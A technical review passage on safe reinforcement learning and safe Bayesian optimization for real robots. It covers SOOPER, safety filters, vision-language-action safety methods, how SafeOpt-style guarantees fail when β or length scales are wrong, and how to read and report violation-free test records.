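SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, has run on a real robot. It starts with a cautious policy, called the prior, from simulation or recorded data. Before each action, it adds the safety penalties so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the future penalties if the robot takes the action and then follows the prior. The robot takes the action only if the total is below a set limit, and otherwise switches to the prior. With a limit of 1 and penalties so far of 0.3, for example,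 the robot can take an action with estimated future penalties of 0.5, but it switches to the prior if the estimate is 0.8. Because this test adds up penalties, it can handle a limit on total motor heat, which GoSafeOpt's backups could not.

The new policy trains inside the learned model. An episode there ends whenever the prior would take over, and the final reward is a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would still collect. The policy therefore learns to avoid a takeover if it can safely do better than the prior. A bonus for uncertain actions makes the robot explore while it works on the task, so SOOPER has no separate exploration stage.

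SOOPER guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. It also guarantees that average regret goes to zero. Both guarantees require the prior policy to be safe and the model's uncertainty estimates to be realistic. For example, if the prior policy becomes dangerous on a wet floor, switching to it will not keep the robot safe.

On hardware, SOOPER taught a race car to reach a goal behind three tyres, acting 60 times a second. The researchers ran the whole learning process five times. By the end of learning, the car earned about twice the reward of its simulation-trained prior, and the measured cost stayed within the budget throughout. They got a similar result with a prior trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving. The cost of hitting a tyre was the car's kinetic energy, so the car could stay within the budget even if it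 gently touched a tyre a few times. The hardware test compared SOOPER only with its prior. The comparisons with other learning algorithms were done in simulation, where SOOPER met the budget on all five tasks in which the robot's dynamics changed after the prior was trained.

### Training behind a safety filter

A safety filter corrects unsafe commands, so the policy can start with random weights. The engineer supplies the filter and any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, which updates the policy using the reward for the corrected actions, often with a penalty for the size of the correction.

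If the filter's model is right and a safe action always exists, every step is safe from the first episode. This guarantee is stronger than a limit on average cost, but it doesn't ensure that the robot will learn to do its task well. Sukhija and colleagues point out that filters can lead to arbitrarily bad exploration, for example by always turning the robot back before it reaches a narrow but safe passage.

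The policy can also come to depend on the filter. If a robot drives at full speed towards every wall and the filter always slows it in time, the policy may not learn to slow down by itself unless training penalizes corrections. Removing the filter after training would then cause a crash. *CBF-RL* is designed to prevent this by training the policy to stay safe without the filter.

Engineers can instead train without a filter in simulation and add one on the robot. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) argues that strict constraints during training can restrict exploration and slow learning, and that a filter added later can enforce limits that were unknown during training. On a real Kinova Gen3 arm and a Unitree H1 humanoid, adding the filter substantially reduced violations and failures that could damage the hardware, but also lowered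 performance. The filter protects the finished policy, but it does not make learning on the robot safe because training has already ended.

### Policies that follow images and instructions

Vision-language-action models are large neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot actions. If someone asked such a robot to put a cup in the sink and a knife was in the way, the network would have to recognize the hazard from the image. Writing a cost function for every such hazard is difficult. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) notes that trials on real robots are expensive and can cause physical harm.

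SafeVLA, an early method for vision-language-action models, used constrained reinforcement learning with a Lagrange multiplier. *ShieldVLA* (2026) criticises such training for leaving some violations or making the robot too cautious. It trains a second network to predict from the images whether the robot can still avoid an unsafe state. Training maximises reward where the robot can do so, and teaches recovery when it is close to danger. The safety labels come from another vision-language model, which scores each scene against a written list of criteria, so any hazard that this model fails to detect will also be missing from the training.

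Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, *ShieldVLA* reduced the total safety cost by an average of 57 percent compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points. These benchmark scores are not evidence that such a model could learn safely on a physical robot. *SafeDojo* (2026) avoids physical trials during learning by training inside a model that predicts future video frames and the risk of collision. *VLSA* (2025) leaves the trained model unchanged and adds a layer that enforces explicit limits while the robot runs.

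### When to tune a known controller instead

If a controller with a few gains can do the task, tuning those gains is usually safer than training a network. Stenger and colleagues note that Bayesian optimization keeps an established controller structure and its theoretical properties, and needs little interaction with the robot. The first drone search took 30 flights. A network would need far more data to learn the same one-metre step, and would first have to learn to stay in the air. With two gains, an engineer can also plot the safe set and check whether it looks plausible, which is impossible for a network with 81,420 weights.

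A neural policy is worth the extra risk when nobody knows a suitable controller structure, as with crawling or acting on camera images. As much of the training as possible should happen in simulation. The engineer can leave a few settings adjustable on the real robot, such as a speed limit or a factor that scales down the network's commands, and tune them with a safe search. For this search, the trained network would be part of the unknown system, as the proprietary on-board controller was for the drone.

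## Checking a claim of safety

The evidence that a search will be safe is usually a theorem about the algorithm and a record of earlier searches without violations. The theorem applies to a robot only if the robot satisfies its assumptions. The record is usually short, and even a method with a high failure rate can complete a few searches without a violation.

### How the guarantee is lost

The β that the theorem requires is always larger than the norm bound B, so a β of 2 can be valid only if the danger function's norm is below 2. Fiedler and colleagues wrote in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that they knew of no implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used the theorem's value. Stenger and colleagues list several hardware studies that set β to 2, including the drone flights, and others that set it to 3, including GoSafe's pendulum. Both groups accept that a constant β can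 still make a search usefully cautious.

Every test on the robot has to be safe from the start, including any test used to choose β. Trying several values and keeping one that causes no violations would therefore not help.

The kernel and the noise level can also be wrong. In the one-test example from earlier, the seed returned a danger of 0, the limit was 1, β was 2, and the model certified settings up to 0.53 length scales away. If its length scale is twice the true one, the model certifies settings up to 1.05 true length scales away. With the right length scale, the upper bound there would be 1.64, well over the limit. The table shows the effect of several errors like this. The last column assumes that the danger function is a random draw from the correct prior.

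| Error in the model | Farthest certified setting, in true length scales | Correct upper bound there | Chance that the danger there exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 1.00 | 2.3% |
| Length scale half the true one | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.015% |
| Length scale twice the true one | 1.05 | 1.64 | 11% |
| Length scale four times the true one | 2.11 | 1.99 | 16% |
| Noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, not 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.10 | 3.5% |
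| Danger varies twice as much as assumed | 0.53 | 1.98 | 16% |

Random noise again matters least. Underestimating how much danger varies is as harmful as a length scale four times too long.

The next measurement may not reveal the mistake. With the doubled length scale, the model predicts a danger of 0 at the edge of its safe region, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. A measurement of 0.9 would be less than two standard deviations from that prediction, so the engineer would have little reason to suspect the model, even though the robot had almost reached the limit.

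A larger B cannot always compensate for a wrong length scale. Fiedler and colleagues point out that a function can belong to the set defined by one squared-exponential kernel and not to the set defined by another with a different length scale. For example, take a danger function that is a single bump with the shape of the true kernel. Its norm is 1 under that kernel. Under a kernel whose length scale is ℓ times as long, the square of its norm is

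1 / (ℓ√(2 − ℓ²))

which grows without limit as ℓ approaches √2. From that point on the norm is infinite, so no choice of B makes the theorem apply. A false belief that danger is monotone can likewise certify an unsafe setting even when every number in the model is right.

### What happens when the values are wrong

Fiedler and colleagues measured how often bounds with a β of 2 fail. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 sets of noisy measurements from each. On average, the true function left the bounds somewhere in the range for 27 percent of the data sets. The measurements came from only a quarter of the range, so some of these failures probably occurred far from any data. The failure rate varied between functions with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points, compared with about 45 if the bounds always failed for some functions and never for the rest.

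A failed bound does not always lead to an unsafe test, so the researchers also ran 10,000 complete searches on each of 100 functions. The rigorous versions of SafeOpt calculated β from a norm bound, with a permitted failure probability of 1 percent. In the table, final performance is the recommended setting's margin above the safety threshold, as a percentage of the best setting's margin.

| Method | Searches that never got started | Searches with a violation | The same, on the worst function | Final performance |
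|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

The paper's discussion concentrates on the worst function, where 2,862 of 10,000 searches with β = 2 included an unsafe test. The average across functions is only 4 percent, but an engineer has one robot and cannot tell whether its danger function is an average one or the worst. The theorem's limit of 1 percent applies to each function separately. With B = 2.5, the average is within that limit, but the rate on one function is 13 times the limit.

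With the correct norm bound B, a million searches produced no violations, though the permitted rate allowed up to 10,000. This extra caution kept almost a third of the searches from starting. Doubling B as a precaution kept more than two thirds from starting.

The rigorous formula does not protect against a wrong length scale. When Fiedler and colleagues used a length scale four times too long, they found violations in 12.6 percent of all searches. They also report 943 violations in 10,000 searches on the worst function, or 9.4 percent. The rate on the worst function cannot be lower than the average, so one of these figures must be wrong, but both are around ten times the permitted rate. A length scale five times too short made the searches perform worse. Using a squared-exponential kernel for functions from a Matérn kernel made almost no difference as long as the length scale was right,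 so an engineer with limited time should check the length scale first.

These experiments used artificial functions of one parameter, and a norm of 10 is a hard test for a β of 2. There is less evidence from hardware. In the 2019 racing study, Wischnewski and others blamed safety violations on wrong model values. According to Stenger and colleagues, that study used a β of 2, a fairly rough Matérn kernel and short, fixed length scales. These are common choices in safe tuning, and the short length scales were meant to be cautious. The review does not give the number or severity of the violations, so the case shows that the problem occurs on real machines but not how often.

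### Replacing the norm bound

Researchers have proposed several ways to avoid guessing B. Each depends on an assumption that tests can refute but not confirm.

LoSBO bases safety only on a Lipschitz constant L and an error limit E. A wrong kernel or β can therefore waste tests but cannot make a test unsafe, and the engineer can adjust β during the search. In the experiments above, LoSBO with a β of 2 had no violations and the best final performance.

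However, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10 percent, which is impossible on a robot. They also set E to twice the largest possible error. LoSBO's safety follows from L and E by a proof of a few lines, so the absence of violations was a foregone conclusion. The experiment did not include a value of L that was too low. In the earlier example with L = 2 and E = 0.2, a result of 0 at the seed certified settings up to 0.40 away. If danger can really rise by 4 per unit of distance, it could be as high as

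0.2 + 4 × 0.40 = 1.8

at that edge, against a limit of 1.

If two results differ by more than 2E plus L times the distance between their settings, then L or E is too low. With the values above and settings 0.1 apart, the difference would have to exceed 0.6, and by then the robot might already have crossed the limit. A very high L avoids this, but doubling L halves the distance that each result certifies. With six parameters, this reduces the certified volume to one sixty-fourth.

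There is also no proof that LoSBO explores everything it could safely reach. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it doesn't on some unusual functions, though they encountered none. For problems with more parameters, they propose a variant, LoS-GP-UCB, that needs no grid. Each test shows that a ball of settings around the tested one is safe, and the computer looks for the highest upper bound on performance inside each ball. They tried it on functions of 2, 6 and 10 parameters, again with L taken from the true function.

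*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as a norm, and estimates the norm from the robot's results instead. But results alone give only a lower limit on the norm. If two noise-free tests both return a danger of 0, a function that is 0 everywhere fits them and has a norm of 0, yet the true danger could still rise steeply just beyond the tested settings.

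An earlier algorithm, *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024), already estimated the norm from data. The 2025 paper adds a proof of safety for the whole algorithm and a tighter estimate. It uses a scenario approach, in which a computer draws many random examples, discards some of the extreme ones and chooses a value that covers the rest. This gives a provable upper limit on the chance that another example from the same source would exceed the value. The weak point is that a robot's danger function need not resemble the randomly generated functions. *PACSBO* also assumes that the danger function belongs to the kernel's set, so estimating the norm does not solve the problem of a length scale that is much too long.

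In 2019, Berkenkamp and others proposed shortening the length scale and raising the norm bound step by step, until the set of allowed functions is large enough to include the true one. Tokmak and colleagues note that this method doesn't guarantee safety or indicate when the set is large enough. Work on estimating norms continues, and *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) illustrates its error bound with a function fitted to 50 data points. The first drone search used only 30 flights, and a safe search needs its norm bound before the first flight.

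Engineers who have tuned similar machines can use those results to choose the model. Rothfuss, Koenig and others proposed learning priors this way in *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2022), which *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (2024) cites. This approach assumes that the new task resembles the old ones. For example, an engineer might estimate the length scale on nine earlier robots and use the shortest for the tenth. If all ten robots are equally likely to have the shortest length scale, there is a 10 percent chance that the tenth has it, and the model would then be overconfident. Reducing this chance to 1 percent would take 99 earlier robots. These figures are too optimistic if the new robot has a heavier arm or a different motor, because it then no longer belongs to the same group as the others.

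Another option is to allow some safety violations but limit their number. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) studies this approach, noting that SafeOpt's guarantee needs strict assumptions. The approach suits a robot that can tolerate a limited number of failures.

### Reading a record without violations

If the assumptions are uncertain, the record of past searches matters more. Suppose that each search has the same unknown probability p of including at least one violation, and that the searches are independent. The chance of n searches without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the p for which this chance is 5 percent:

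p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If ten searches all finish without a safety violation, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate of searches with a violation is 26 percent. If the true rate were higher, ten searches in a row without a violation would happen less than 5 percent of the time.

| Searches, all without a violation | Highest plausible rate per search |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
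| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Confirming a failure probability of 5 percent by experiment alone would take 59 searches without a violation, or 2,950 runs of the robot at 50 tests per search. A single violation in ten searches raises the highest plausible failure rate from 26 to 39 percent.

Counting tests instead of searches makes the record look much better, but tests within a search are not independent. On the real Franka arm, GoSafeOpt completed three searches of 50 tests each without a violation. If these were 150 independent tests, the highest plausible violation rate would be 2 percent per test. However, the algorithm chooses each test using earlier results, and all tests in a search share a seed, a kernel, a limit and a sensor calibration. A length scale that is too long therefore affects every test. The risk also changes during a search, because early tests are close to the seed and later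 ones are often near the limit.

Statisticians can allow for this with an effective number of tests. For searches of m tests, with a correlation r between violations in the same search, it is

total tests / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With r = 0.1, the 150 tests provide as much information as about 25 independent tests, and the highest plausible rate rises from 2 to 11 percent. With r = 1, they provide only as much as three, and the highest plausible rate is 63 percent. Three searches are too few to estimate r, so it is safer to base a claim on the number of searches.

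A rate per test also doesn't show how many searches had a violation. In GoSafeOpt's simulated reaching task, about 0.1 percent of tests were unsafe, or roughly four tests in 20 searches. Anywhere from 5 to 20 percent of the searches could have been unsafe, depending on whether the violations all happened in one search or each in a different one. A crash that ends a search, as on the drone, makes the rate per test look better because the robot never runs the dangerous tests that might have followed.

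Ten searches on one robot with the same kernel and seed differ mainly in their noise, so they are reasonable evidence about an eleventh search on that robot but weak evidence about another robot. In the experiments by Fiedler and colleagues, running 10,000 searches on one function would have given a very precise estimate of its violation rate, but the rate on the next function could have been completely different.

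A search can also avoid violations by hardly exploring. SafeOpt with B = 20 had no violations, but more than two thirds of its searches never got started. The number of violations therefore means little without the number of new settings tested and how close those settings came to the safety limit.

The count also depends on how a violation is defined. If the limit applies to the underlying danger, noise can push a measurement over it at a safe setting. Fiedler and colleagues suggest preventing such false alarms in LoSBO by setting E to twice the largest possible error, as they did in their experiments. The underlying danger then stays below the limit by at least the largest possible error, so no measurement can exceed the limit. When the variation is real movement of the robot and not sensor error, a measurement above the limit counts as a violation.

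### What the published studies cover

Only 16 of the 110 hardware studies that Stenger and colleagues reviewed used safe exploration. Six of these used laboratory demonstrators such as small drones and a pendulum, and five used industrial equipment such as motors and precision drives. Two used walking robots, and the other three used a soft gripper, a race car and a robot that plays hockey. None of the 17 medical studies used safe exploration, though some may have protected people in other ways, such as by allowing only a narrow range of settings. The reviewers searched the main robotics and control venues systematically but do not claim to have found every study published elsewhere.

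Most of the safe studies fixed β and the model's length scales in advance. Stenger and colleagues say it is not always clear how to choose these values for a truly unknown system. They see an important next step in demonstrating, outside the laboratory, how to determine the values before a search begins.

Few benchmarks could settle such questions. Many comparisons use functions drawn from a Gaussian process and give the algorithm the same process as its model. This is useful for comparing rules for choosing tests, but it removes the main danger, which is a wrong model. In a harder test, the algorithm isn't given the length scales, and a realistic test uses a robot or a validated simulator. TuneControl, the collection that Stenger and colleagues started, contains 34 variants of two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and controlling the water level in connected tanks.

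A fair comparison of algorithms takes many runs. On one of the pole tasks, three rules for choosing tests were each used to tune four gains, in 20 runs of 40 tests per rule, and the differences between the rules were not statistically significant. A hardware paper that compares two safe algorithms over three or five runs can detect only very large differences.

### What a credible report states

Stenger and colleagues provide a checklist for reporting benchmark results. It includes the task, the ranges of the parameters, the number of tests and repetitions, the starting settings, the full model, the competing methods, the computing time and the statistical test. They also recommend showing the robot's trajectories, since a good score can hide strange behaviour. They wrote the list for plain Bayesian optimization, so a claim of safety needs some further information:

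- the formula for each danger score, its limit, and whether the limit applies to the underlying danger or to every run
- the evidence that the seed was safe, including how many times the robot ran it
- the values of β, the length scales, the prior variance, the noise level and any B, L or E, with the source of each
- whether the researchers fixed these values before the first hardware test or changed them after seeing results, and how many pilot searches they ran
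- the number of searches, the number of tests in each, and what differed between searches, such as the seed, the robot or the day
- the number of searches with a violation, the size of the largest one, and every search that ended early
- how many new settings the robot tested and how close they came to the limit
- how often a person, a backup controller or a filter intervened.

The source of each value matters as much as the value itself. A search is a fair test of a length scale that an engineer took from a simulator beforehand. If the engineer instead chose the length scale after a pilot search crashed, later searches without a crash are weaker evidence, because on the next robot the engineer will have to choose one without first seeing a crash.

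A claim that meets this standard is longer and more modest than "no violations occurred." A researcher might report that in ten searches of 40 tests each on one arm, with different seeds, the measured tilt never exceeded 26 degrees but came within 2 degrees of it in eight searches. The researcher would add that the length scales came from a simulator, that β was set to 3 without a proof to justify it, and that up to 26 percent of searches on that arm could still plausibly violate the limit.
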